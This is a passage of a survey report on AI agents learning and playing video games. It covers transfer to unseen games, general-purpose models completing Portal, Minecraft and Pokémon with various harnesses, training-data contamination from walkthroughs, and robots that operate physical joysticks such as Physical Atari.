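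Lumine 2 also made hours of progress in games it was not trained on, including Honkai: Star Rail and Phantom Blade Zero, an action game. This is a weaker result than finishing them. Kaneko (2026), in a news story for the Japanese games site AUTOMATON, writes that the agent's performance varies from game to game and that it can be rather clumsy. According to *Lumine 2*, the agent repeatedly fails at remembering what happened and learning during play, and controlling the character is no longer the main obstacle.

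| Test | What was new | Training on the test game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NitroGen, generated layouts | Levels | Yes, from videos | About as good as on fixed layouts |
| NitroGen, removed role-playing game | A game of a known genre | 30 hours of recordings | 5–52% better than training from scratch |
| Lumine, Wuthering Waves | A game of a known genre | None | Finished a 100-minute mission |
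| Lumine, Honkai: Star Rail | A game with a new way of fighting | None | Finished a five-hour chapter |
| ZETA, Grand Theft Auto VI | A sequel | No recordings from the sequel | No success rate |
| Lumine 2, Phantom Liberty | A story and area in a known game | Only on the original game | Finished the main story |
| Lumine 2, Phantom Blade Zero | A game of a known genre | None | Hours of progress |

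No paper in this group shows an agent mastering a clearly new genre. The closest result is Lumine's play in Honkai: Star Rail, where the fights were new to the agent but much of the rest was familiar.

### Learning from self-play and from generated games

People usually learn a new game by playing it, without first studying recordings of someone else's button presses. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) first learns from people but can also improve through its own play. It adds Gemini models to SIMA, the agent that watches the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. If an agent can practise like this in an unseen game, its developers don't need recordings of that game. Testers would still have to limit the practice time, or the comparison with people would have the same problem as the early Atari results.

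Lu and colleagues describe Player-1 (October 2026) as using reinforcement learning in artificial game environments to improve on what an agent can learn from demonstrations. Developers can make as many of these games as they like and vary them deliberately.

*From Game Generation to Game Playing* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) combined generated games with behaviour cloning. An AI programming agent wrote 41 small games for Roblox, a platform for user-made games, each meant to teach a skill such as aiming or jumping over gaps. For every game, it also wrote a scripted player that could read the exact positions of enemies and targets. The researchers kept only the scripted players' successful runs and used them to train a small model called Script2Play.

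Script2Play receives a written instruction and the current frame, and outputs keyboard and mouse actions. It doesn't get the privileged information that the scripted player has. People also learn from teachers who know more than they do, and learning from the scripted player seems compatible with controller-only play because the restriction applies to what an agent gets during the test.

Scripted play was better training material than human play in a direct comparison. Liu and colleagues trained two copies of the same model on Minecraft, one on about 8.7 hours of scripted play and the other on the same amount of human play. On tasks left out of the training, the script-trained copy succeeded 53.3% of the time and the human-trained copy 35.1%. Increasing the human play to 40.4 hours raised the success rate only to 40.6%. Scripted play goes straight toward a stated goal, which probably makes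 it easier to learn from.

### How far practice carries over

Liu and colleagues also measured how well a model trained on one kind of game plays another. They trained separate models on fighting, crossing obstacles and dodging, then tested each on three unseen games made with a different engine. Each model played each game ten times, and the scores run from 0 to 1.

| Training games | Monster Shoot | Obstacle Run | Last Stand |
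|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting | 0.722 | 0.066 | 0.108 |
| Crossing obstacles | 0.000 | 0.215 | 0.139 |
| Dodging | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.744 |
| All three | 0.969 | 0.288 | 0.428 |
| None, random actions | 0.008 | 0.000 | 0.088 |

The models transferred skills to new games with different graphics, but mostly only when they had practised the skill the new game needed. The model trained on dodging did well in Last Stand, where the player has to survive, but scored nothing in the other two games. Training on more skills didn't always help. Models that had also learned to cross obstacles tended to keep running forward in Last Stand and fell sooner.

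These results support the earlier worry that an agent with only a collection of narrow skills could pass a test in which every new game belongs to a familiar genre. But this model was small and had no memory beyond the current frame. A larger model that reasons about what is on the screen might transfer more of what it learned to new games.

### Trained players against general models

In November 2026, Liu and colleagues compared Script2Play with NitroGen and several general-purpose models on five small 3D games from the OmniGameArena collection. The table shows average scores on the same scale from 0 to 1.

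| Player | Gameplay used in training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Script2Play | 150 hours of scripted play | 0.640 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | None listed | 0.473 |
| GPT-5.5 | None listed | 0.463 |
| GameScaling-9B | 1,600 hours of human play | 0.361 |
| NitroGen | 40,000 hours of human play | 0.064 |

Without further training, NitroGen scored about a seventh as much as Gemini. It was barely better than random play in two of the three games for which Liu and colleagues give a random score. The design of the comparison explains a good part of this apparently bad result for learning from recordings.

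The researchers chose games in which the player has to follow a written instruction, because they had trained Script2Play to do that. NitroGen can't take text input, so it had to play without the instructions. In the game Cue Chase, it scored 0.02, while Script2Play scored 1.00 and Claude Opus 4.6, one of the general models, scored 0.84.

The games also paused while the players computed. This didn't put NitroGen at a disadvantage compared with its own earlier tests, but it removed any benefit from being fast. The general models would probably have done much worse in real time, as GPT-6.2 Sol did in Grand Theft Auto V.

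NitroGen's developers expected users to fine-tune it for each new game, and nobody did so here. That is the right condition for a test of general intelligence, though it is a little unfair for judging NitroGen as a product.

A smaller problem is that the scores are imprecise. In the main comparison, the models that Liu and colleagues ran themselves played each game only five times, and Script2Play's score in Obstacle Run has an uncertainty range of 0.10 to 0.64. They give no range for NitroGen, so its figures apparently come from an earlier evaluation. The gap between 0.064 and 0.473 is probably too large to be chance, but the order of models with similar scores isn't reliable.

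The comparison shows that 40,000 hours of copying button presses didn't give NitroGen a way to work out the goal of an unfamiliar game. A person without instructions would at least try things, notice what raised the score and change their approach, but NitroGen has no memory for storing the results of what it tries. The comparison doesn't show that recordings are a poor way to train an agent, because GameScaling-9B, which also learned from human play but can follow instructions, scored higher than Claude Opus 4.7 (0.328) and GPT-5.4 (0.309).

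The general models in the table were already several versions old. Liu and colleagues tested newer ones on a separate set of Minecraft tasks, where Gemini 4 Argon succeeded 82.7% of the time and Script2Play, which had been trained on Minecraft, succeeded 69.6% of the time.

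## Complete games and live matches played by general-purpose models

In 2026, general-purpose models finished two well-known games from beginning to end. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed the puzzle game Portal in September, and four agents running Google's Gemini 4 Argon killed the final boss of Minecraft in October. Neither run was controller-only play. Each was a single run on a famous game, so the two successes are better read as case reports than as test results. Lumine 2 also finished long storylines, but it had trained on recordings of people playing, whereas Astra and Argon were not built for games.

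### GPT-6 Astra in Portal

In Portal, released in 2007, the player carries a device that opens two linked holes in walls, floors or ceilings. Whatever enters one hole leaves through the other at the same speed. In a typical puzzle, the player must work out where to put the holes, for example so that a long fall into one becomes a leap out of the other.

A developer who goes by cozyblaze had GPT-6 Astra play *Portal* and published the controller software, settings and logs. *Incredible! A foreign developer had GPT-6 Astra play Portal on its own* (Rocky, 2026) summarises the project notes. At the start of each turn, the game paused and Astra received a screenshot 360 pixels high, the character's exact coordinates and the camera angle. Astra then wrote a plan that set how far to turn, how long to hold each movement key, and when to jump or fire. The game resumed while the software carried out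 the plan.

A plan could cover up to 99 seconds of play, but most must have been far shorter. tbreak's *GPT-6 Astra completes Portal* puts the active play at roughly two hours, and Astra made 3,336 tool calls, or about two seconds of play per call. The whole run took 23 hours and 43 minutes, so the game stood still for nearly 22 hours. Astra's playing time was quite ordinary, and almost all of the delay came from thinking.

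The run would have cost $571.18 at OpenAI's list prices, but cozyblaze's $200 monthly subscription covered it. The model had very little human help. Until the ending, its only instruction was to complete the game, without hints or a walkthrough, and cozyblaze had switched off web search. A capacity problem at OpenAI interrupted the session once, and the session resumed in a faster mode. After the ending, cozyblaze told the model to let the credits play.

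The coordinates and camera angle gave Astra an advantage over human players, who have only a rough sense of where the character is standing. Astra could calculate a turn in degrees and then check exactly how far it had moved. These numbers don't show where to place the portals, so they probably helped much more with steering than with the puzzles. A second run without them would show how much they helped. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, cozyblaze doesn't regard the run as a benchmark.

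### Four agents in Minecraft

Minecraft has no fixed story, but it has a final boss, the Ender Dragon, and reaching it takes a long chain of steps. The player starts empty-handed in a randomly generated world, makes tools, and builds a portal to a dangerous second world called the Nether. The player then uses materials from the Nether's creatures to make Eyes of Ender, which point the way to an underground stronghold and open the portal inside it that leads to the dragon.

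*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how four agents defeated the game's dragon in 27 hours and 14 minutes. The researchers gave them only that goal, with no strategy or assigned roles, and didn't intervene during the run. The agents wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times. The model calls cost about $520 at an introductory price, or $1,040 at the standard one.

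The agents played through Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots, which gave them their position, health, inventory and surroundings as text rather than images. To act, an agent wrote a short JavaScript program, such as one that walked to a certain place and mined all the iron nearby, and read the text that came back. A path-finding plugin worked out the route. This program interface also gave the agents a good deal of privileged information, including the blocks behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state.

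However, the game kept running while the agents read results, thought and wrote their next programs. The run lasted about 27 hours, or 81 Minecraft days of 20 minutes each. Each agent had a program running only about 40% of the time, and monsters could still attack during the rest. This presumably contributed to the death rate, which averaged one death per agent every 11 minutes. The difficulty was set to Easy, on which monsters do less damage.

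In Minecraft, a thrown Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold. One agent threw two from different places, recorded their flight every 50 milliseconds and calculated where the two lines crossed. It travelled 1.3 kilometres and found the portal room 43 metres from the calculated point. Human players use the same method, but they usually judge the direction by eye.

The fight with the dragon went much worse and took nearly 14 hours. Ten crystals on top of tall pillars kept restoring the dragon's health, and no agent pointed this out until about 21 hours into the run. Any beginner's guide to the fight explains the crystals, and Faldor and colleagues write that the model knows a great deal about Minecraft from its training data. A model can evidently fail to use what it learned in training when it needs it.

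Faldor and colleagues cite a median of 45 hours for people to finish Minecraft's main story. The team of agents took 27 hours, or about 109 hours of play when each agent's time is added together. Neither figure is directly comparable with the human median, because the people, unlike the agents, had to look at a screen, and most of them probably weren't hurrying.

According to ifanr's *菜就多练？* (2026), an open-source bot called AltoClef had already finished Minecraft automatically in May 2021 by following task logic that its developers had written. Completing a game through this kind of interface therefore isn't evidence of general intelligence on its own. In 2026, by contrast, the model wrote the programs itself, which is good evidence of long-term planning and programming but much weaker evidence about playing video games as people do.

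Faldor and colleagues report the first run they launched rather than the best of many, but one run can't show how often the method works. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* covers a different Minecraft test that lasted 141 hours. Astra got further in that test than any other AI system, but after an exploding monster killed it, it spent several hours growing potatoes.

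### KradleBench

KradleBench, from November 2026, is closer to a live match. Models and an expert human carry out tasks in Minecraft while the game is running. The leading model finished ahead of the human overall but behind in combat.

Kradle, the platform behind the benchmark, has a software kit for building Minecraft agents in Python. The kit is older than KradleBench, but it suggests that the models played through code, much as the Gemini team did, while the human presumably used a screen and ordinary controls. If so, the overall result compares players who had different information. The models' slow responses could explain the human's lead in combat, where there is the least time to think. But the comparison included only one expert, who may simply have been unusually good at fighting.

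### What the Pokémon harnesses supplied

In 2025, the long game that general-purpose models most often played was Pokémon, a series of role-playing games in which the player explores a region, trains creatures and wins badges from eight local champions. The older games suit slow models because usually nothing happens until the player presses a button.

Early harnesses gave the models a lot of help. On Anthropic's public stream, Claude Plays Pokémon, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a navigation tool and text from the game's memory, but still needed about 35,000 actions to get near the third champion. Google's Gemini finished Pokémon Blue with separate copies of the model for jobs such as navigation and boulder puzzles. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow-up* argues that Claude's stream was the best test of progress in the models themselves, because harnesses for other models gave more help.

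Claude finished Pokémon Red in 2026, after repeated changes to its harness. The developers had removed a second copy of Claude that criticised its notes, and added tools for zooming in and saving parts of screenshots. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokemon* says the game is too long and expensive to be a rigorous benchmark. Without reruns of the older models in the newer harness, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the model rather than the harness.

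Anthropic then reported that Claude Fable 5 had finished a later game, Pokémon FireRed, from raw screenshots, with no maps, navigation aids or other game data. Anthropic didn't publish the harness, the number of steps or the cost. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes a public version of the harness that Hu built in about 800 lines of code. Each turn, the model received one screenshot and its own notes, and it could only press buttons or rewrite the notes. It won the first badge after 1,785 turns, which cost $65.40.

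This run comes closer to controller-only play than the Portal and Minecraft runs in what the model perceived and how it acted, although there was no sound. The statements about its timing are hard to reconcile. Hu writes that the game never paused while the model was thinking, but also that the in-game clock advanced only about 19 minutes during a session of 6 hours and 45 minutes. The instructions told the model that the game advances only when it acts. The discrepancy makes little difference in a game that mostly waits for the player.

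| | Portal | Minecraft | Pokémon FireRed, Hu's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-6 Astra | Four Gemini 4 Argon agents | Claude Fable 5 |
| Information | Screenshots, exact position, camera angle | Text from the game's data | Screenshots and its own notes |
| Actions | Timed sequences of inputs | JavaScript programs | Short runs of button presses |
| While the model thought | Game paused | Game kept running | Unclear |
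| Result | Finished | Finished | One badge of eight |
| Time | 23 h 43 min | 27 h 14 min | 6 h 45 min |
| Cost at list prices | $571 | $520–1,040 | $73.50 |
| Human help during the run | Resumed after one interruption | None | None |

The two finished games cost similar amounts and took about a day each, but they tested different abilities. Astra had to interpret a 3D scene, with no time limit. The Minecraft agents had to act while the game kept running, but they didn't need to interpret visual input.

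### Memorised walkthroughs

People have written guides to all three of these games for years, and the models' training data probably includes many of them. This is a form of contamination, meaning that the training data gives away part of the test. It affects even a model that receives only the picture.

Hu found unusually direct evidence that a model was using prior knowledge of the game. At turn 78 of the FireRed run, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it should collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop in the next city. The parcel didn't come up in the game until turn 219, and the on-screen text was in Chinese, so the model can't have read the name off the screen. Hu had also told it not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon. *Claude Plays Pokemon*, an account of Anthropic's 2025 stream, mentions a similar reminder in Claude's instructions. Such reminders can't erase what a model remembers,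 though they may stop it from trusting its memory over the screen.

In *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu followed up by giving the same model and harness another 2,000 turns in Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, a fan-made modification of FireRed. Fans released the translated version in January 2026, so the model had little or no guide material to learn from.

| After 2,000 turns | FireRed | Team Rocket Edition |
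|---|---|---|
| Progress, in human playing time | 2.5–3 hours | 40–60 minutes |
| Cost | $73.50 | $113.44 |
| Times the model wrote "blocked" | 264 | 905 |
| Repeated conversations | 6 | 34 |
| Repeated frames | 8% | 11% |

An hour's worth of progress therefore cost about $25–29 in FireRed and $113–170 in the modified game. The model learned which water it could cross, and after losing a battle it wrote a plan, trained its team and won the rematch. But it was bad at finding its way. It walked past a building it needed later, and when a character sent it there, it couldn't connect the instruction with the place it had seen.

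Hu's estimate that memorised guides account for about half of the model's fluency in FireRed is more precise than the evidence allows. The comparison rests on one run of each game, and Hu acknowledges that the modified game starts in a much harder maze, which might have slowed a person down too. The model also still had its general knowledge of Pokémon, such as how battles and menus work, so the comparison mostly concerns knowledge of the map and the story.

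Other runs are consistent with this. Fable 5 progressed even faster in Pokémon Sapphire, and Hu found in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* that it remembered that region about as well. Kimi K3 knew FireRed's story but not its map. In *Kimi K3 Plays Pokémon FireRed with Vision Alone*, Hu calculates that each Fable 5 action cost 4.5 times as much as one of K3's, but reaching roughly the same point in a forest cost $16.45 with K3 and $21.85 with Fable 5. This implies that K3 took about three times as many actions, although that may just be because it is a weaker player.

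No similar evidence exists for the Portal run. Astra couldn't look up solutions during the game because web search was switched off, but it may have already learned some.

### Whether recall should count against a model

Recall is a good method if the test is whether a model can complete a long task using everything it knows. Many people play with a guide open and are still considered to have finished the game. Following a guide also takes skill, because the player has to recognise the places it describes, carry out the moves and recover when something goes wrong. The 605 deaths in Minecraft suggest that a model can be far from doing this smoothly.

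The reply that people use walkthroughs too doesn't help much here, because the proposed test of general intelligence is whether an agent can learn a game. A person who followed a walkthrough from start to finish wouldn't have shown that either. People can also put the guide away, which a model can't do with its training data. A fair comparison could give both sides a guide or use a game for which none exists.

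Hu proposes a next experiment that rearranges the map of FireRed but keeps the graphics and rules the same. A model that relies on recall would then head for places where towns used to be. Testers could also give both versions to people who have never played either, to find out how much of any slowdown comes from the new map being harder.

Suppose those people take three hours to get through the original opening and four hours for the rearranged one. If a model needs 2,000 actions for the original, the added difficulty alone should raise that to about 2,700 for the rearranged version. If it needs 6,000, the other 3,300 are a rough measure of the effect of memory. Some of those 3,300 actions would come from losing useful knowledge and some from following knowledge that has become wrong. A completely new map with new place names would remove most of the second kind.

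For Portal, the equivalent would be a set of new puzzles that designers build after the model's training ends and keep private. The puzzles would use the same device and physics, so the model could still use its general knowledge of the game but couldn't have memorized the solutions.

AI GameStore's remakes and the private games in ARC-AGI-3 already prevent models from relying on memorised solutions, and Astra did very well on the ARC-AGI-3 games, but all of these games are short. In Pokémon, the player sees one screen at a time and has to remember how hundreds of them connect, which is roughly what Fable 5 failed to do. Hu estimates that the 2,000 turns covered only about 1% of Team Rocket Edition, so testing whether a model eventually learns its way around would require a much longer run, preferably with a newer model.

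## Experiments in which a machine moves the controller

Agents nearly always play video games through a digital connection. A few researchers have instead used a machine to move a real controller, usually a joystick with one button. The most thorough of these projects is Physical Atari, in which a robot learned six Atari games by watching a screen through a camera while the games kept running.

### The Physical Atari robot

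Javed and colleagues presented the robot at a reinforcement learning conference in Montréal in August 2026. They work at Keen Technologies, the research company of John Carmack, who programmed the games Doom and Quake.

The robot holds an unmodified Atari joystick and operates it with three servos, which are motors that turn to a given position and stay there. One tilts the stick forwards and backwards, another tilts it left and right, and the third presses the fire button. The joystick plugs into a small computer with a five-inch screen, which runs the games in the Arcade Learning Environment and reads the stick's five wires. A webcam points at this screen, and a desktop computer turns the camera picture into commands for the servos.

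Javed and colleagues say Physical Atari costs under $1,000 to build, though that figure probably excludes the desktop computer. The parts they bought for the robot cost about $400, and a home 3D printer makes the rest in about 12 hours.

In the first versions of the robot, screws came loose, the servos' plastic gears failed, and the joystick wore out because the robot moved it too roughly. The researchers switched to metal gears, smoothed the movements and added a reflex that briefly releases a servo if it draws too much current. After that, the robots ran for weeks. They have to be this durable because the agent makes about 300,000 decisions in a single training run.

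The tags around the game's picture carry less information than a score display would. One of the two reward tags shows only whether the latest reward was 1, −1 or 0, so the agent can't tell a large bonus from a small one. The other changes whenever a new reward arrives, so that the agent doesn't count two quick points as one.

### How long the robot takes to respond

To measure the response time, Javed and colleagues replaced the game with a simple test. The screen showed one of 18 tags, each standing for a joystick action, and a timer started. The camera captured the tag, the computer looked up the matching action, and the servos moved the stick. The timer stopped when the joystick's wires registered the right position. The researchers averaged 30 trials for each movement. Most movements took about 165 milliseconds, although a few took 123 to 131.

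At 60 frames per second, 165 milliseconds is about ten frames. The Goomba from the earlier example would walk 30 of its 180 pixels in that time, so a robot this fast could still make Mario jump.

The measurement covers the display, the camera, the image processing and the servos, but not the time a neural network needs to choose an action. Two of the agent's settings probably add to the delay in a real game. The agent chooses an action on every second camera frame, or 15 times per second, so it can't react to an enemy that appears just after a decision until the next one. The network also receives a running blend of recent frames. A moving ball leaves a fading trail in this blend, which lets the network detect its direction, but new objects look faint at first. If each new frame counts for an eighth of the blend, as the settings suggest, an object reaches half strength after about five camera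 frames, or a sixth of a second.

Javed and colleagues describe 165 milliseconds as comparable to typical human reaction times. In his *UpperBound 25 talk notes* (2025), John Carmack recommends trying a web reaction test, on which people average more than 160 milliseconds. But those tests usually measure a single prepared press in response to an expected signal. A person in the middle of a game presumably takes longer, and so does the robot once its network has to choose the action.

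Delay harms some learning methods much more than others. According to Carmack, most older methods that learn the value of each action get only somewhat worse, while many of the newer methods, which need far less practice in ordinary Atari experiments, fail. These newer methods predict what will happen after each action and assume that the action takes effect immediately. A method's ranking in paused play may therefore be a poor guide to its ranking on a robot.

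### Learning six games

In the first experiment, the robot learned Pong, Seaquest, Ms. Pac-Man, Assault, Asterix and Kangaroo, with the same settings for every game. The researchers ran each game four or five times, for about five and a half hours per run. The runs took about 145 hours in total, and nobody had to intervene. The agent improved in every game, and repeated runs of the same game gave similar results.

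That is very little practice for an agent of this kind. Mnih and colleagues gave each of their deep Q-networks roughly 160 times as much.

The comparison covers only the amount of practice, because Javed and colleagues report average reward per step rather than game scores, and give no human results. Their experiment therefore shows that the agent improved, but not how well it ended up playing. The 2025 slides for Keen Technologies' *Research Directions* described human-level performance as something that "looks feasible", so the robot presumably hadn't reached it by then.

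### A second robot of the same design

In the second experiment, agents practised the six games for six hours each. The researchers then tested each agent twice without further learning, once on the robot it had practised with and once on a different robot and joystick of the same design. The agents did worse on the unfamiliar robot in all six games, and the difference was largest in games that need precise timing.

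In Pong, the agent on the second robot moved its paddle in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. A slight difference in timing could cause this. For example, if the paddle moves 4 pixels per frame and on the first robot stops ten frames after the picture that prompts the decision, the agent learns to decide 40 pixels early. If the second robot takes twelve frames, the paddle overshoots by 8 pixels. That is half the height of a 16-pixel paddle, so a ball the agent meant to hit with the center would be at the edge.

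These numbers are invented, but a constant difference like this fits the near misses better than random unsteadiness, because random errors would sometimes cancel out. The researchers changed both the servos and the joystick, so the experiment can't show which caused the difference.

Some agents in Pong and Kangaroo also kept learning after the change. Performance fell at first and then improved over the next six hours. There were only two or three such runs per game, but they suggest that the agents had kept what they learned about the game and mainly needed to adjust to the new machine.

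The result makes an agent's failure on a robot harder to interpret. An agent can correctly predict where the ball is going and still lose almost every point because a contact closes a thirtieth of a second late. Testers who saw only the final score might conclude that the agent didn't understand Pong.

### What the builders did for the agent

The agent picks one of the 18 Atari actions, as it would in software, and the servos move to positions that the researchers set by hand. On a scale of 4,096 steps, for example, the position for "right" is 82 steps from the centre and the one for "left" is 123. The agent doesn't have to find the joystick, take hold of it or work out how far to push.

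The agent in Physical Atari doesn't have to work out the goal, because the tags report every reward. Physical Atari tests whether an agent can learn despite delay, imperfect pictures and differences between machines. It provides almost no evidence about manual skill, or about whether an agent could work out the goal from the game itself.

An earlier version of the robot, which used a shop-bought Atari 2600+ console and software that read the score from the camera picture, came somewhat closer to a human player's situation. Carmack writes that reading the score reliably was "surprisingly, the trickiest thing" about the project. His team had several score readers and still worried that they would fail during a public demonstration. Some games were unsuitable because the score is hidden or moves around, and others because a player has to pull a switch on the console to start again. Displaying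 the reward as a tag solved the score-reading problem but also removed a difficulty that a robot in an ordinary living room would face.

Carmack adds that people don't look at the score much while they play. An agent that needs a separate signal for every point therefore learns differently from most human players, with or without a robot.

The real joystick did cause one problem that ordinary Atari experiments leave out. In Atlantis, the direction of the stick determines which gun fires, so the wrong gun fires if the button servo moves slightly before the stick servo. The agent can allow for this more easily if its input includes its last commands to the servos. Most Atari agents don't receive that information, but the one in Physical Atari gets a record of its recent actions along with the picture.

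### A robot trained in simulation

Researchers can also train an agent in software before putting it on a robot, which avoids wearing out the robot during training. *Sim2Real Reinforcement Learning for an Arcade-Playing Robot* describes a project that did this with Pong, using a Stretch 3, a wheeled robot with one arm, to move an arcade stick.

The arm took about 300 milliseconds to return the stick to the centre, which is nine frames at the simulation's 30 frames per second. This time apparently covers only the movement, while the 165 milliseconds for Physical Atari also include the screen and camera. The difference in speed between the two machines is therefore larger than these figures show.

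Researchers usually simulate a delay with a queue, which passes each of the agent's actions to the game a fixed number of frames later. If the agent alternates between up and down on every frame, the game receives the same alternation after the delay. To do this on a real controller, the arm would have to move the stick from one side to the other in 33 milliseconds, but this arm needs about 300 just to reach the centre. The queue reproduces the delay but not the stick's movement, so an agent could learn to rely on sudden reversals that the arm can't make.

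The project's developer replaced the queue with a model of the stick's movement. If the agent changes from down to up, the game might receive "down" for four more frames, then no direction for four frames while the stick passes through the centre, and then "up". The agent can't choose again until the movement is complete. If it leaves the stick where it is, there is no delay.

At first, every simulated change took exactly nine frames. This was too easy because the agent could rely on the constant timing, and agents trained this way did badly on the real robot. The developer then measured about 1,100 movements over an hour and drew the simulated delays at random from a distribution that matched the measurements, with a little extra noise.

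| Simulated Pong | Training steps | Approximate final result |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 3 million | 20 |
| Constant delay of 15–20 steps | 50 million | 18 |
| Random delay based on the measurements | 500 million | 14 |

The score is the agent's points minus its opponent's, so the highest possible score is 21. At 30 steps per second, 500 million steps take at least six months of play. Physical Atari's agents learned for about six hours, or about twelve in the longest runs. Nobody has compared the two methods on the same robot and game.

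On the real robot, the agent found a position from which it could win while hardly moving the paddle. This is a legitimate way to win, and people use similar tricks, but an agent that rarely moves the stick rarely has to deal with the delay, which is the problem the project was meant to study. The win is therefore weak evidence that the agent had learned to time its movements. The project's equipment list includes only the robot and the stick, so it is also unclear whether the agent watched the game through a camera or received the frames as data.

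### A continuous joystick without a robot

*CALE* (Farebrother and Castro, 2024) adds a simulated joystick to the Arcade Learning Environment, which an agent can push to any position. The agent outputs the stick's distance from the centre (r, from 0 to 1), its angle (θ) and a value for the fire button, instead of choosing one of 18 actions.

The game still receives one of the same 18 inputs, because an Atari joystick contains only switches. Software first converts the stick's position into a horizontal and a vertical part:

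x = r × cos θ and y = r × sin θ

It then compares each part with a threshold, τ. The stick counts as pushed left if x is below −τ and right if x is above τ, and the vertical direction works the same way. One of Farebrother and Castro's examples has r = 0.61 and θ = 2.53 radians, which gives x ≈ −0.50 and y ≈ 0.35. Depending on τ, this stick position can produce three different inputs.

| Threshold τ | Far enough left? | Far enough up? | What the game receives |
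|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Yes | Yes | Up and left |
| 0.4 | Yes | No | Left |
| 0.6 | No | No | No direction |

A high threshold makes the stick less responsive. At 0.9, the agent can't produce a diagonal, because x and y are each only about 0.71 when the stick is fully tilted at 45 degrees. Farebrother and Castro found that higher thresholds led to worse play, and used 0.5 for most of their experiments.

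Farebrother and Castro trained an agent designed for continuous control on 60 games. It did much worse than the deep Q-network, which chooses from a list of actions, except in a few games such as Asteroids and Bowling. This is only weak evidence that a continuous stick makes the games harder. Farebrother and Castro hadn't tuned their agent for these games, while other researchers had tuned the deep Q-network. A version of their agent that chose from a list performed even worse. The usual Atari software also limits an agent to the actions that matter in each game, which in Breakout means four instead of 18. CALE, their continuous-control version of the software, can't do this.

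CALE falls between a digital connection and a robot. The agent has to learn how far to push the stick, which it doesn't in Physical Atari, where the positions are preset. But the simulated stick has no weight and can jump from far left to far right between two decisions, so the agent doesn't learn to cope with slow or uneven movement.

### Earlier robots with joysticks

Keen Technologies' slides describe a robot playing a video game as "kind of a stunt", but a new one as far as the company knew. A group at Iowa State University had tried something similar in *Robotic Video Game Learning Using Self-Detection* (Kazatsker, Cao and colleagues, 2011). Their robot, a humanoid upper body with two arms and a webcam, faced a large television.

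A script made the robot grasp a joystick clamped to a table. The robot then moved the stick at random and stored the paddle's position on the screen for each position of its arm. To play, it moved its arm to the stored position that had brought the paddle closest to the ball's current location. The robot learned how the stick moved the paddle, but the researchers supplied the rule of following the ball.

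The robot also had to work out which object on the screen it controlled. Software compared movement on the screen with the commands sent to the arm. An object counted as the robot's own if it moved mostly when the arm moved and stayed still when the arm was still. This took about four seconds and was right for every object the software could track long enough. People do the same when they start an unfamiliar game and push the stick to see what happens.

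The camera picked up glare from the television that disrupted the software, so Kazatsker and colleagues wrote their own version of Breakout with a white background and large, textured objects. Even in this simplified game, the robot returned only about 60% of the balls, which works out to an average of 1.5 returns per miss.

Another project taught a robot to handle a joystick that wasn't connected to a game. In *From exploration to control* (2019), a search program looked for three-second arm movements that would leave a joystick in many different positions. It found a variety of movements for Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot, including some that pushed the stick with parts of the body other than the gripper. Physical Atari's builders programmed this skill by hand. An agent without preset positions would have to learn it as well as the game.

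### Robot hands on keyboards and gamepads

Carmack says that people who think AGI with a body is close should ask a humanoid robot to pick up a joystick and learn an obscure video game. Robot hands improved considerably in 2026, but the best-known demonstrations involving games don't meet this challenge.

In *Fingers as Legs*, Kazemipour, Zheng and Katzschmann (2026) trained a robot hand at ETH Zurich to walk on its fingers and press the arrow keys of a keyboard while holding itself up. The hand learned the presses by reinforcement learning in a simulator. In a test with 32 commands, it pressed the right key 29 times. The other three times, it reached for the up key and hit the neighbouring Shift key. The median time from command to key press was 0.25 seconds, which is longer than Physical Atari's whole response time even though it doesn't include reading a screen.

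The same hand completed two levels of the puzzle game Sokoban, in 9 and 12 moves. But a person issued every command, the hand had no camera, and an operator had lined up the keyboard beforehand. The hand had learned to press keys but not to play the game, so the headline of Leong's *Creepy Robot Hand Crawls Across Desks, Types And Plays Retro PC Games* (2026) overstates what the hand did.

eWeek's *1X Reveals Humanoid Robotic Hands That Can Pour Tea, Zip Jackets* (2026) includes a picture of an Xbox controller in the hands of NEO, a humanoid robot from the Norwegian company 1X. Each hand has 25 joints, including the wrist. 1X's *NEO’s Hands* (2026) lists many tasks, such as picking up coins and plugging in a charger, but no video game, and it doesn't specify whether the robot performed them by itself or under remote control. The picture is evidence that the hands fit a gamepad, but not that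 NEO has learned to play a game.

| Machine | Controller | How it came to move the controller | What chose the moves in the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Atari | Atari joystick | Preset positions | An agent that learned on the robot |
| Stretch 3 | Arcade stick | Probably preset positions | An agent that learned in simulation |
| Iowa State robot | PC joystick | Scripted grasp, then random practice | A rule written by the researchers |
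| Baxter | Joystick | Search for useful movements | There was no game |
| ETH Zurich hand | Keyboard | Reinforcement learning in simulation | A person |
| NEO | Xbox controller | Not published | Not published |

General-purpose models have recently begun to control robots as well. In *RoboARC* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each used a robot arm and three cameras to play a physical buzz-wire game, in which the player guides a loop along a bent wire without touching it. Each model made eight attempts in a row.

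| Average share of the wire covered | First four attempts | Last four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65% | 94% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35% | 63% |

Astra completed the whole wire on its seventh and eighth attempts. Each model made only one series of eight attempts, but both improved by nearly 30 percentage points on a physical task. A buzz wire is much easier than a video game in one respect, because it stays still while the player thinks. A model that takes several seconds to reply can do well at it and still be far too slow for Pong.

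## What a physical controller adds to the test and what it confuses

Requiring a robot makes the test harder, but it also makes failures harder to explain, as the Pong agents' near misses on an unfamiliar robot showed.

### The case for a robot

John Carmack has posed the challenge of having a humanoid robot pick up a joystick and learn an obscure game. In his 2025 talk notes, quoted in Notes by Lex's *John Carmack is working on game-playing robots*, he calls it a "reality check" for people who expect "full embodied AGI" soon.

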